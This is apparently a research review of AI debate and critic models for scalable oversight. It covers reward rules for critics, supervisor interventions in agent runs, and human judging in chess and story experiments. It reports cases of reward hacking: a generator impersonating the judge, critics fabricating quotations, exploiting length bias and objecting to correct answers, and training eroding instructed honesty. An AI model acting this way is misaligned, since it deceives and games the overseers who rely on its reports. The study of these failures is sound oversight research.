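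Most experiments leave out the search for an alternative. Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits, with a small classifier as the judge. The judge could see only a few pixels, chosen by two players. The researchers made one player argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, so the honest player didn't have to find the right answer. They had good reason to fix the roles, since they wanted to know whether honesty beats lying and needed one player to lie. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time when the six pixels came from a debate.

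Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. For each question, one debater was assigned the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. This is a strong result about comparing answers, but even the judges with no help saw both answers, so they knew more than the database overseer, who has not heard of the log at all.

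*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer the model would have given anyway, much as an agent defends its own choice, and an opponent argues for the other of two options. The judge was less likely to accept a wrong answer than when the model argued alone, but also slightly less likely to accept a right one. Because the opponent was given its option, it did not have to find an alternative itself.

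The 2026 studies use newer models and more human judges, but they do not test the search for alternatives. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote one true and one false statement on each of a hundred questions about little-known science and technology, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend them. The experiments had 507 human participants in total. In the main debate condition, judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Judges in the consultancy condition went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Because the debate group started lower, its advantage is smaller in final accuracy than in improvement. Every judge chose between the two statements before the debate began.

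*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate helps a weaker judge decide if a stronger model's answer deserves a reward. This decision is close to an overseer's choice to approve or refuse. But the study aims for accurate rewards, and it mostly doesn't examine whether debate uncovers the right answer when the model's answer is wrong.

Comparing alternatives and finding them are related skills, so these results may still be relevant to finding them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, trained models to pick an expert's action over one that the untrained model had suggested. On simulated household tasks, this training alone raised one model's success rate when acting on its own from 50% to 62%, while training it to imitate the expert raised the rate to 86%. On simulated science experiments, comparison training helped more than imitation.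 Practice at choosing between actions can evidently make a model better at producing them, but how much it helps varies a lot by task.

A direct test would use cases where the agent's answer is wrong, show the judge only that answer, and count how often the critic proposes a better one.

### Replacing an agent's action

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) ran something close to that test, though without a human judge. Their agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they paid compensation for late deliveries, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock. A program then checked the shop's final records exactly, down to the cent for refunds.

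A second model supervised each run. Before every irreversible action, such as a refund or an e-mail to a customer, it received the run so far and the pending action. It could let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it with a different one. If it replaced the action, the researchers restored the environment to the moment before the action, carried out the replacement, and let the same agent finish the job. The supervisor could not add an explanation, so in effect it proposed an alternative without pointing out a flaw.

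The agent might have done better on a second try anyway, so they also replayed its original action from the same point. They ran five replays of each kind. If $m$ of the replays with the replacement succeed, and $n$ of those with the original action, the replacement scores

$$\frac{m-n}{5},$$

which is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate without it.

The supervisors watched 62 runs in which the agent was heading for a failure it reliably repeated and 25 in which it was heading for success. They did not know which were which. The table shows changes in percentage points.

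| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Change in success, failing runs | Intervened in good runs | Change in success, good runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | 0.0 |

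The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run and left most of the good ones alone, so they were evidently good at detecting problems. Their replacements raised the success rate by less than half. Some of that shortfall comes from allowing only one replacement per run, since an agent that makes several independent mistakes may need several corrections. But the gap between detection and correction is large, and it is the best evidence so far that a model can detect a problem much more reliably than it can propose a good alternative.

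Many of the replacements were only partial alternatives. For example, instead of correcting a refund, a supervisor could make the agent open a document it had skipped and leave the next decision to the agent. GPT-6.1 Sol did this in 81% of its interventions in failing runs, and the other supervisors did it in 41% to 48%. Sol gained the least of the five supervisors, and Canale and Soulis suggest that an agent that reads the right document early can still repeat its mistake later. Sol gained more, 45.2 points, when it saw each full run afterwards and knew that the run had failed. An overseer gets advice before the agent acts, so the smaller gain is the relevant one for her.

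A confident correction can also do damage. Canale and Soulis showed thirteen models a failed run in which the only error was a missing or incomplete e-mail to a customer. Nine models replaced the e-mail, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five replays. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund of €2.66 to €12.26, although the check had found no fault with the refunds. The agent then failed all five replays, but it succeeded in three of five when it kept its own refund. A person who saw only the two amounts could not have told which was right.

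Needless interventions during good runs did no measurable harm. In most of them, the supervisor replaced the agent's refund or e-mail with its own, and the agent still completed the task. Such interventions could easily do harm where a single wrong action causes lasting damage, and 25 runs are too few to rule out rare disasters. The proportion of failing runs was also artificially high. If only one run in fifty were going to fail, a supervisor with Gemini's error rates would interrupt about four good runs for every failing one, and a supervisor with Luna's error rates would interrupt about sixteen.

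The agents in this experiment were small models, and one of them produced most of the failing runs. Every task also had an exact right outcome. The experiment showed that the supervisors could often put a failing run back on course, but it did not show that they could improve on an action that was only adequate.

### Arguing for the other verdict

When a decision has only two possible outcomes, a critic that disagrees also names the alternative. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) studied such a case in *Dissenting Explanations*. People had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with the help of a model's verdict and an explanation for it. When they also saw an explanation for the opposite verdict, they relied less on the model's wrong verdicts, and their overall accuracy did not fall.

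Buçinca and colleagues found no such reduction in overreliance when they gave people a second suggestion in the exercise study. The number of options may explain the difference. With seven exercises to choose from, both suggestions could be wrong, and they were whenever the AI erred in that study. When there are only two possible verdicts and one is wrong, the other must be right. Most decisions an overseer makes are more like choosing an exercise. If a critic tells her not to restore the backup, she still needs to know what to do about the database.

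### Criticism and counterplans in human groups

Management researchers compared criticism with counterproposals long before anyone did so with language models. In devil's advocacy, a person or subgroup criticizes a plan without offering an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, the opposing side writes a full counterplan based on different assumptions, and the group debates both plans.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary consensus in a laboratory study, *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986). Groups that used either method made better recommendations than the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy, but did not produce better recommendations. Members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their group's decision, so people may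 not enjoy having a critic even if it helps them.

Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than giving people only an expert's recommendation. It did not establish the same advantage for dialectical inquiry, which uses a counterplan.

This challenges the second premise, because a critic may not need to supply an alternative if people do as well with criticism alone. But people in these experiments could generally work out a better plan once someone had shown them what was wrong with the first. Similarly, an overseer who knows about the transaction log but has overlooked it might remember it after reading a sharp criticism of the backup. If she has never heard of such a log, she can agree with the whole criticism and be no closer to thinking of it.

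Research on dissent raises a different difficulty. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared people who sincerely disagreed with a group to people who were openly playing devil's advocate, and found that the sincere dissenters stimulated more and better ideas. A related study, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (Nemeth, Connell and colleagues, 2001), found signs that a devil's advocate led people to think up further support for the view they already held.

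A critic instructed to object to everything resembles the devil's advocate, and an overseer may soon learn to discount it. The supervisors in ReplayRCA could let an action proceed, and usually did when the run was going well, which made their objections informative. ReplayRCA had no human overseer, so it could not test whether people would respond to such a critic as they do to a sincere colleague.

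## Which alternative is the strongest, and whether a critic is rewarded for finding it

A critic that can find good alternatives and is willing to name one may still name the wrong one. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, each attempt gets a score called a reward, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more common. The third premise is that this reward favours the strongest alternative over one that merely sounds good. But "strongest" can mean several things, and a reward that suits one meaning may work against another.

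### Three meanings of "strongest"

The strongest alternative could be the one the overseer would choose, by her own values, if she knew all the relevant facts. It could also be the one most likely to change her mind, or the one closest to the agent's action, which gives the sharpest contrast because so little else differs.

In the database case, these could be three different options. Suppose the overseer, if she knew the facts, would score the agent's plan to rebuild from last night's backup at 60 out of 100. She would give 85 to replaying the transaction log because it keeps today's orders, but the method is new to her, so there is only a 40% chance that she would switch to it. She would give only 50 to restoring the database vendor's three-day-old snapshot, a copy of the whole system, because it loses more work than the backup does. But a vendor's snapshot sounds safe, so there is a 70%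 chance that she would switch to it. She would give 62 to running the agent's rebuild at night, when it disturbs fewer people, and there is a 50% chance that she would agree to it.

Write $a$ for the agent's action, $q$ for the foil and $U$ for the value of an option by her own values. The expected gain from proposing $q$ is then

$$G(q) = P(\text{she switches to } q) \times [U(q) - U(a)].$$

| Alternative | Value | Chance that she switches | Expected gain |
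|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the log | 85 | 0.4 | 0.4 × 25 = 10 |
| Restore the vendor's snapshot | 50 | 0.7 | 0.7 × (−10) = −7 |
| Do the same rebuild at night | 62 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |

The snapshot is the most persuasive of the three and the only one that would leave her worse off. The log replay is the best by her values and also brings the largest gain, but the best option does not always bring the largest gain. If the critic knew of an option worth 95 that she would accept only one time in twenty, proposing it would gain her 0.05 × 35 = 1.75 on average, less than proposing the log replay would. For an overseer who makes the final decision, the most useful sense of "strongest" is therefore the highest $G$.

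The formula assumes that she either switches or approves the agent's action, and it leaves out anything she learns while deciding. It therefore slightly undervalues the night rebuild. If she asks why the agent wants to rebuild now rather than tonight, the agent has to explain the timing, and the answer may be useful even if she then approves the original plan.

### What a critic could be paid for

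A training program has to calculate the reward from something observable, so it cannot reward the highest $G$ directly. The table below gives the average reward the critic would get for each alternative under five possible rules.

| The critic receives | Log replay | Vendor's snapshot | Night rebuild | What someone has to observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if she switches | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Her decision |
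| 1 if she switches to something better, −1 if she switches to something worse | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0.5 | Her decision and which option is better |
| The alternative's value, whatever she decides | 85 | 50 | 62 | The value of an option she may never try |
| The improvement $U(q) - U(a)$, if she switches | 10 | −7 | 1 | Her decision and the values of both options |
| The value of whatever she ends up doing | 70 | 53 | 61 | The result of one action |

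A critic rewarded for changing the overseer's mind proposes the snapshot. This reward rule is also the easiest to run because it requires only her decision.

If the reward depends on checking which option was better, the critic stops proposing the snapshot but proposes the night rebuild instead. A reward that only distinguishes better from worse gives the same credit for an improvement of 2 points as for one of 25, so the critic proposes a small improvement that the overseer will probably accept. Rewarding the critic for the alternative's value, regardless of her decision, favours the log here, but it would also favour the option worth 95 that she almost never accepts.

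The last two rules both rank the alternatives by $G$. Rewarding the improvement requires knowing how both options would have turned out, which is possible in a simulation that can return to the moment of decision and run each of them. Rewarding the value of whatever she does requires only one result. The average reward is then $U(a) + G(q)$, and since the critic cannot affect $U(a)$, it does best by choosing the foil with the highest $G$. It also receives 60 if it proposes nothing, so it scores higher by proposing nothing than by proposing the snapshot.

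That seems to favor the last rule, but someone still has to measure the result by the overseer's real values. If she restores the snapshot and the database runs smoothly afterwards, she may give the critic full marks and discover the missing orders a month later. Luck also affects each result, so the critic needs many cases to learn from. Where results are slow or hard to measure, developers are likely to fall back on the overseer's decision or a model's imitation of it, which is the first rule again.

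Under that rule, a better judge would help only up to a point. If the overseer switched exactly when the alternative was better than the agent's action, the critic would get no reward for proposing the snapshot. But it would get the same reward for proposing the log replay as for the night rebuild, so it would have no reason to look for the better of the two.

### Why a contest might still lead to the best answer

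The debate proposal by Irving and colleagues rewards the players for winning, and it addresses this problem by training the agent as well as the critic. The game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In their holiday example, Bob only needs to name a better destination than Alice's, so Alice needs to name the best one.

With a perfect judge, the database agent would learn this in stages. It first proposes the rebuild, and the critic beats it with the night rebuild. The agent then learns to propose the night rebuild itself, so the critic has to look further and finds the option of replaying the log. Eventually the agent proposes replaying the log itself, and no foil beats it. This takes many rounds of training on similar cases. An overseer who uses a critic for a single decision gets only one round, and the critic may well stop at the night rebuild.

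Real judges make mistakes. If the overseer trusts snapshots too much, the agent could learn to propose the snapshot. Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The argument for the snapshot need not contain a lie, but it omits that the copy is three days old, and the other player has a strong incentive to point that out. If the claim is right, both players tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. Irving and colleagues present the claim as empirical and worry that people may believe whatever they already wanted to hear.

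Their formal argument shows how much a limited judge could achieve if the claim held. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some very large number. The judge cannot count them, so Alice also states how many are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. If both sides play perfectly and have enough rounds, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. If there were no opponent, the same judge could settle only problems whose solutions she can check directly.

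Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect machine learning to reach that limit. Proving that a perfect player would win by telling the truth does not show how to train one, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on this kind of oversight should focus on learning.

The theory does not require the judge to know about an option in advance. But if she does not understand what replaying a log involves, naming that option may not be enough, and she may not be able to tell which player is right about it.

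### Rival parties who can leave things out

Economists have studied a similar hope, that people with competing interests will bring out the truth. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) analyse parties who try to influence a decision by supplying information that the decision-maker can verify, so they can withhold facts but not invent them.

They find that competition may be unnecessary to bring out all the relevant information if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. She can treat silence as bad news. If an agent recommends restoring a backup without giving its age, she assumes that the backup is old, so an agent with a recent backup will say so. If she is unsophisticated or not well informed, competition is not generally sufficient, though it can bring out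 more if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

As Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the point, all the facts are revealed if, whatever they are, at least one party wants them known.

An overseer who does not know an option exists cannot infer anything from the fact that nobody mentions it. She knows that backups have an age, so she notices when nobody states it, but she does not know that there is a log to ask about. Her suspicion can protect her only on matters she already has in mind, and she depends on one of the parties wanting to raise any others.

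The agent gains if the overseer approves the rebuild, and the critic gains if she refuses it. If replaying the log were the only alternative, the critic would have to mention it to win. But there are several alternatives, and a critic rewarded for changing her mind has a higher expected reward from proposing the snapshot, which has a 0.7 chance of changing it, than from proposing the log, which has a 0.4 chance. If the agent replies that the snapshot is three days old, and this reduces the snapshot's chance to 0.2, the critic's next choice is the night rebuild, at 0.5. Both models might therefore have information about the log, and proof that it is intact, without either of them gaining anything by telling her.

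The assumption that nobody can invent facts also fails. Language models can easily invent them, and some learn to do so when they are rewarded for it.

### What DeepMind's critics learned

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested a zero-sum reward. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model supplies the reward. Reward hacking means learning to exploit that model's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

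The experiment used competition-style mathematics problems. The generator wrote a solution, and the critic then argued that it was wrong. A single model of about the strength of Gemini 2.5 Flash learned both roles, which creates a risk of collusion. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It read each solution and critique and gave eight verdicts on whether the final answer was correct. If a fraction $r$ of the verdicts favoured the generator, the generator received a reward of $r$ and the critic received $1 - r$.

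The researchers compared this with training in which the judge saw only the solution. They also trained a model with rewards based on the correct answers, to estimate how well it could do with a perfect judge. In the other conditions they used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who saw only the solution | 72.6% |
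| Judge who also saw a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the ordinary judge and the correct answers. The gap was less than five points, so accuracy rose by only about two points. The gain is probably real, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

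The bigger difference came after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. Less than a third of the way through training, it was doing this in about 90% of cases. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. This is valuable because a developer who lacks the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

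The results for the critic are less encouraging. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues then penalised critiques over a word limit. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all kept the contest balanced, and the critic could still think privately at any length. They warn that a limit may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. They also think critics trained this way will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

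The critic often pointed out steps that the generator really had skipped. Even with the limit, though, it also complained about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex, and these complaints occasionally won it a verdict.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe critiques that used bold type and capital letters to insist that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. They compare the ideal critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest possible case regardless of the truth, and they accept that it may lie. That suits their purpose because they discard the critic after training and keep only the generator's first answer. A critic that lies would fail the database overseer, because she reads its critiques while making her decision.

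The critic in this study also attacks answers without proposing its own. It is instructed to find an error that changes the final answer, and the judge decides only whether that answer is correct. The study is good evidence that a zero-sum reward can improve the generator's answers but also encourages empty objections. It does not show which alternative a critic would pick if it had to offer one.

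A preliminary experiment in the same study is closer to that question. The researchers showed the judge two solutions by the same model and asked which was better. This resembles comparing a fact with a foil, but without any arguments. They had hoped a correct solution would make a wrong one look less convincing. Instead, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. An overseer who sees the rebuild and the snapshot side by side could make the same mistake.

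Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic with a reward calculated from the correct answers, while keeping the generator fixed. The critic learned reasonably well when it only had to say whether a solution was right, but it improved slowly when its reward depended on the judge reaching the right verdict. That second reward is close to the rule that rewards good switches and penalizes bad ones. The slow progress suggests that a well-chosen reward may not achieve much if the judge is hard to persuade of the truth. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too resistant to changing its verdict, but they did not establish the cause.

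When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the critic became less honest. It often made up quotations from the generator's solution, and the judge tended to accept them as real. Letting the generator reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable. Training with the weak judge and a reply reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no reply. The replies used capital letters and made accusations of their own, but they drew the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

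### Critics that objected to correct answers

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a worse result for the judge. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, their main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and the task was again competition mathematics. The proposer wrote a solution and the critic responded. In the longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic responded a final time.

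The proposer's accuracy rose, and with the weak judge it ended between the accuracy reached without a critic and the accuracy reached with rewards based on the correct answers. But in the longer debates, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first fifty training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to emphatically call every solution incomplete or inadequate, whether or not it had found an error. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer in its first statement, then declared the solution wrong in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same trend appeared with a stronger judge, but later.

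Wells and colleagues blame the design of the game, in which the critic speaks last and always gains when the judge rejects the solution. They suggest penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They are unsure whether such fixes would produce a sound procedure or just lead the critic to find another trick.

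The accuracy results come from one run of each condition, and Wells and colleagues say they worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic. The problems were also easier than DeepMind's. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of them before training, whereas their own model still had much to learn. That may be one reason the results differ, and DeepMind's strict word limit may be another. Neither explanation has been tested directly. In both studies, though, critics learned to make poor objections while the model they were criticising improved.

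Wells and colleagues also mention that when both debaters could propose a solution, the two often gave essentially the same one, then either agreed or argued about trivial details. This is fine if the shared answer is right, but it means that letting a second model propose its own answer doesn't guarantee a competing one. Wells and colleagues chose to study a proposer and a critic partly because that arrangement produces disagreement by design.

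Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, asked whether it is worth making the critic more persuasive at all. They did not train the models. They generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then had a weaker model estimate the chance that the solution was right after reading each critique. If $J(s,c)$ is that estimate for solution $s$ and critique $c$, an ideal contest would select the solution that achieves

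$$\max_s \min_c J(s,c),$$

which is the solution that still looks best after the critique that damages it most. In this formula, the strongest critique is the one that does most to change the judge's mind, whether or not it is true.

To approximate the contest, Gould and colleagues calculated what would happen if each side picked its most successful attempt from a limited number, such as ten. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the debaters and 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles. In programming and formal proof, when the judge saw no critique, choosing the solution it rated highest tended to reduce accuracy. An ordinary critique corrected this, and choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference.

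If that result holds up, developers could avoid rewarding critics for persuasion with little loss. Gould and colleagues are rightly cautious, because their method could not detect a small benefit and their problems may have been too easy for a better critic to help. The DeepMind study, however, found that critics which did not learn alongside the generator worked no better than having no critic, in a test that was also preliminary. The results may disagree because choosing the best of ten solutions puts much less pressure on a fixed critic than thousands of training attempts, during which a generator can learn what the critic overlooks.

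### When the agent's action is already the best

If no alternative is better than the agent's action, $U(q) - U(a)$ is zero or negative for every foil, and the critic can do no better than agree. A critic that must always object will instead invent a flaw or propose a false alternative, meaning one that is infeasible, irrelevant or worse than the agent's action.

Suppose the log is damaged and the agent has already proposed the night rebuild, worth 62. A critic that has to offer a foil proposes the snapshot, worth 50. If the overseer still has a 70% chance of switching, she loses 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 points on average because of the objection. Suppose also that whenever the agent is wrong, the critic proposes an intact log and gains her 10 points, as in the original case. The critic would then do more harm than good unless the agent was wrong at least 46% of the time. A critic that could agree,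 and knew when to, would be useful even if the agent was wrong only once in a hundred decisions.

The simplest remedy is to let the critic agree, and DeepMind tested this. It instructed the critic either to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, with a warning that misleading the judge would be a failure, or to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Early in training, the critic often conceded. By late in training it rarely did, and both sets of instructions led to the same combative behaviour. Under a reward of $1 - r$, the critic loses whenever it convinces the judge that a correct solution is correct, so training removed the honesty that the "Honest Broker" instructions required.

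The less friendly instructions included one useful idea, which was that a critic unable to find an error should tell the judge which part of the solution deserved the closest attention. This gives the critic an alternative to conceding that the solution is correct or inventing an error, and an overseer could use that advice even if she knew little about databases.

Allowing a critic to agree works better when it isn't rewarded for disagreeing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used existing models, without training them on the debates, and had the critic decide whether it agreed with the proposed answer before arguing for its view. In the three of five model pairings where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when the proposer argued alone, and rejected right answers about as often. When these critics made mistakes, they usually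 endorsed a wrong answer. If the overseer would otherwise have been right, that is better than inventing objections, but it does not help her when the agent is wrong.

A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge*, an online post about experiments of this kind, objected that a critic free to agree is an assistant to the grader, and that oversight research needs to test opponents who are trying to win. The reply conceded that the setup was not adversarial. The objection has some force, because a critic that behaves well before training may not do so afterwards, as the DeepMind study shows. But an overseer needs a critic that disagrees when it has something better to offer, and whether it is also her agent's adversary matters only if that makes it search harder.

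Changing the reward is therefore more promising than changing the instructions, but allowing a draw may not be enough. In DeepMind's preliminary tests, debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

*MADA-RL* (2026) uses a reward that makes disagreement pay only when it is correct. Its critic reads a question and the answers that other models, called generators, have given, then gives an answer of its own. It may repeat theirs or propose something different. Apart from a term for length, its score is

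$$2R_{\text{acc}} - 2\,\text{acc}_G,$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is the reward for accuracy and $\text{acc}_G$ is the share of the generators' answers that were correct. Suppose $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all the generators were right, the critic scores 0 for agreeing and −2 for proposing a wrong alternative. If they were all wrong, it scores 2 for finding the right answer and 0 for another wrong one. On any given question a right answer is worth two points more than a wrong one, so the critic gains nothing from objecting for its own sake.

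This reward depends on knowing the right answer, and it treats every wrong answer alike. A critic for database repairs would need to learn that the night rebuild is slightly better than the agent's plan and the log replay is much better. Developers could measure these differences by corrupting test databases, trying each repair, and recording what it saved and how long it took. They could then reward the critic based on the result of whichever repair the judge chose, even when the critic proposed nothing. They could not try every medical treatment or business strategy on the same case, so there they would have to rely on someone's opinion of which alternative was better.

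## Whether an overseer can judge an alternative she could not have produced

When nobody can try both the agent's action and the critic's alternative, the choice between them depends on the overseer's opinion. The fourth premise is that she can judge the alternative once she sees it, although she could not have produced it. This relies on a common idea in AI oversight, that judging is easier than generating. The idea is plainly true of some tasks. For example, most people can check a finished sudoku, including many who could not have solved it. It is less clear that the idea holds when she has to choose between two actions and the models arguing about them know far more than she does.

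### How good a judge she has to be

She does not need to understand the alternative fully. She only needs to accept good alternatives often enough, compared with bad ones, to come out ahead. Let $p$ be the share of the critic's alternatives that are better than the agent's action. Let $h$ be the chance that she accepts a better one and $f$ the chance that she accepts a worse one. If a good switch gains her $g$ on average and a bad switch costs her $l$, she is better off with the critic when

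$$p\,h\,g > (1-p)\,f\,l.$$

Suppose gains and losses are the same size, and she judges both kinds of alternative correctly with the same probability $a$. Then $h = a$ and $f = 1-a$, and the condition becomes $p > 1-a$. A judge who is right 88% of the time, like those who read the debates about science-fiction stories, benefits if more than 12% of the critic's alternatives are better than the agent's action. A judge who is right 55% of the time benefits only if more than 45% of them are better.

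An overseer can judge an alternative much better when someone can test it. After a trial replay of the transaction log, she can compare the recovered orders with the bank's record of payments, without knowing how a log works. If the critic suggests moving the company to a different database system over the next year, she has no such test and has to weigh the arguments.

### Two games of Deception Chess

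*Deception Chess* (2023) describes how a few members of the online forum LessWrong tried out the premise with chess. A weak player faced a computer and took advice from three stronger players. One adviser wanted him to win, and the other two secretly wanted him to lose. The account is by Zane, who was the honest adviser in the first game.

The player in that game, Alex, was the weakest of the four, rated very roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale. The strongest adviser was rated about 1500 to 1600, and Zane estimated the computer's rating at 1200 to 1300. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent has an expected score of about 9%. Alex won the game, which took about two and a half of the three hours allowed.

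Alex's account supports the premise. He wrote that the advisers had recommended many moves that he recognised as good but would not otherwise have considered. He found it much easier to judge which suggestion would leave him best off than to find the best move himself. He concentrated on the moves and did not try to test which advisers were honest, though he treated agreement among all three as a strong signal. At the end, he assigned a 70% probability to one of the deceivers being the honest adviser.

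Alex also had some luck. On move 21, the honest adviser supported an aggressive queen move. One of the deceivers also thought it was the best move, so he argued against it by making up a warning that the queen could get trapped. Alex played something safer, and a chess engine later showed that the warning was correct. The same deceiver had spent most of the game giving good advice to build trust, but the computer's position collapsed before he could exploit that trust.

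The second game had a new player, Max, and new advisers. Max was new to chess, and his advisers were rated roughly 1900 on Chess.com. The computer's official rating there was 1400, which the organiser considered somewhat inflated. The time limit was again three hours, and they used a little over two. Max had trouble with chess notation, and at least once he played a different move from the one his advisers had suggested.

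Max lost because he followed a deceiver's suggestion to take a rook with his knight. The honest adviser insisted it was a horrible blunder, but time was running short, so Max took the rook immediately. The computer then took his queen, which he could have foreseen by looking one move ahead. After the game, Max said he was sure that the adviser who suggested the capture had been lying, and once he learned that there were two deceivers, he identified the other with 90% confidence. Alex had misjudged the advisers but judged most of the moves correctly, which matters more for an overseer.

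The organiser noticed that the advisers in the second game could hardly discuss anything with Max beyond the next move or two. They relied on general principles instead, which made it harder for the honest adviser to justify his suggestions. Either side can appeal to a principle such as "keep your pieces active", and a novice cannot tell when the position is an exception.

These are two informal games, and the wider skill gap may not have caused the loss. Max was also confused about notation, afraid of running out of time, and facing different deceivers. Some forum members thought the confusion spoiled the test because it had little to do with deception. Others replied that experts advising a much weaker person have to deal with such confusion, so it belongs in the experiment. The second group has a point, since an overseer who does not know what a replica is could approve the right repair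 and have someone carry it out on the live database.

### Readers who judged a chess debate

In *AI debate*, Willis (2023) posted two chess positions for readers to judge, with arguments he had written for imaginary AI advisers. He intended the exercise for amateurs rated below about 1500 on the international scale.

In the first position, a truthful adviser recommended moving the queen, and a deceptive one recommended exchanging queens. All three readers who chose a move chose the exchange, which was weaker. One of them had a US rating of 2100, far above the level Willis had in mind. Willis conceded that the two moves were too close in strength to make a good puzzle, which makes the result less alarming.

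One of these readers, a club-level amateur, explained the decision in detail. At first the reader leaned towards the truthful adviser. But that adviser had not mentioned what looked like Black's best reply in one line, and had given a long sequence of moves that the reader could not follow. This seemed deceptive, so the reader switched to the other adviser. A chess engine later confirmed that the unmentioned reply was the best move, so the reader had found a real gap in the argument but was wrong to infer deception from it. Even so, both advisers' moves were probably better than the one the reader had first thought of.

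In the second position, readers could question the advisers, but the advisers could not respond to each other. The same reader asked several questions and ended up 75% confident in the deceptive adviser. The honest recommendation would have left White ahead by the equivalent of about two pawns, and the deceptive one left White behind by about as much. The reader had tested several replies to the deceptive move but not the capture that refuted it, and said afterwards that they had no realistic chance of finding it. Willis pointed out that asking the honest adviser about this move would have exposed the disagreement. If the advisers had been able to answer each other, the honest one could have raised the capture without being asked. A critic should therefore see the agent's reasons and be able to answer them.

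### Correcting mistaken beliefs

Carro and colleagues tested judgement on a larger scale, in the experiment where people became more accurate after a debate but not after a consultancy. Of the 507 participants, 92 were in the main debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, while the others took part in variants such as group discussions. Final accuracy was 57.6% in the debate group and 48.8% in the consultancy group, a gap that could easily be due to chance with groups of this size.

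The changes of mind are more informative.

| | After a debate | After a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Changed from the wrong answer to the right one | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Changed from the right answer to the wrong one | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence before (out of 100) | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

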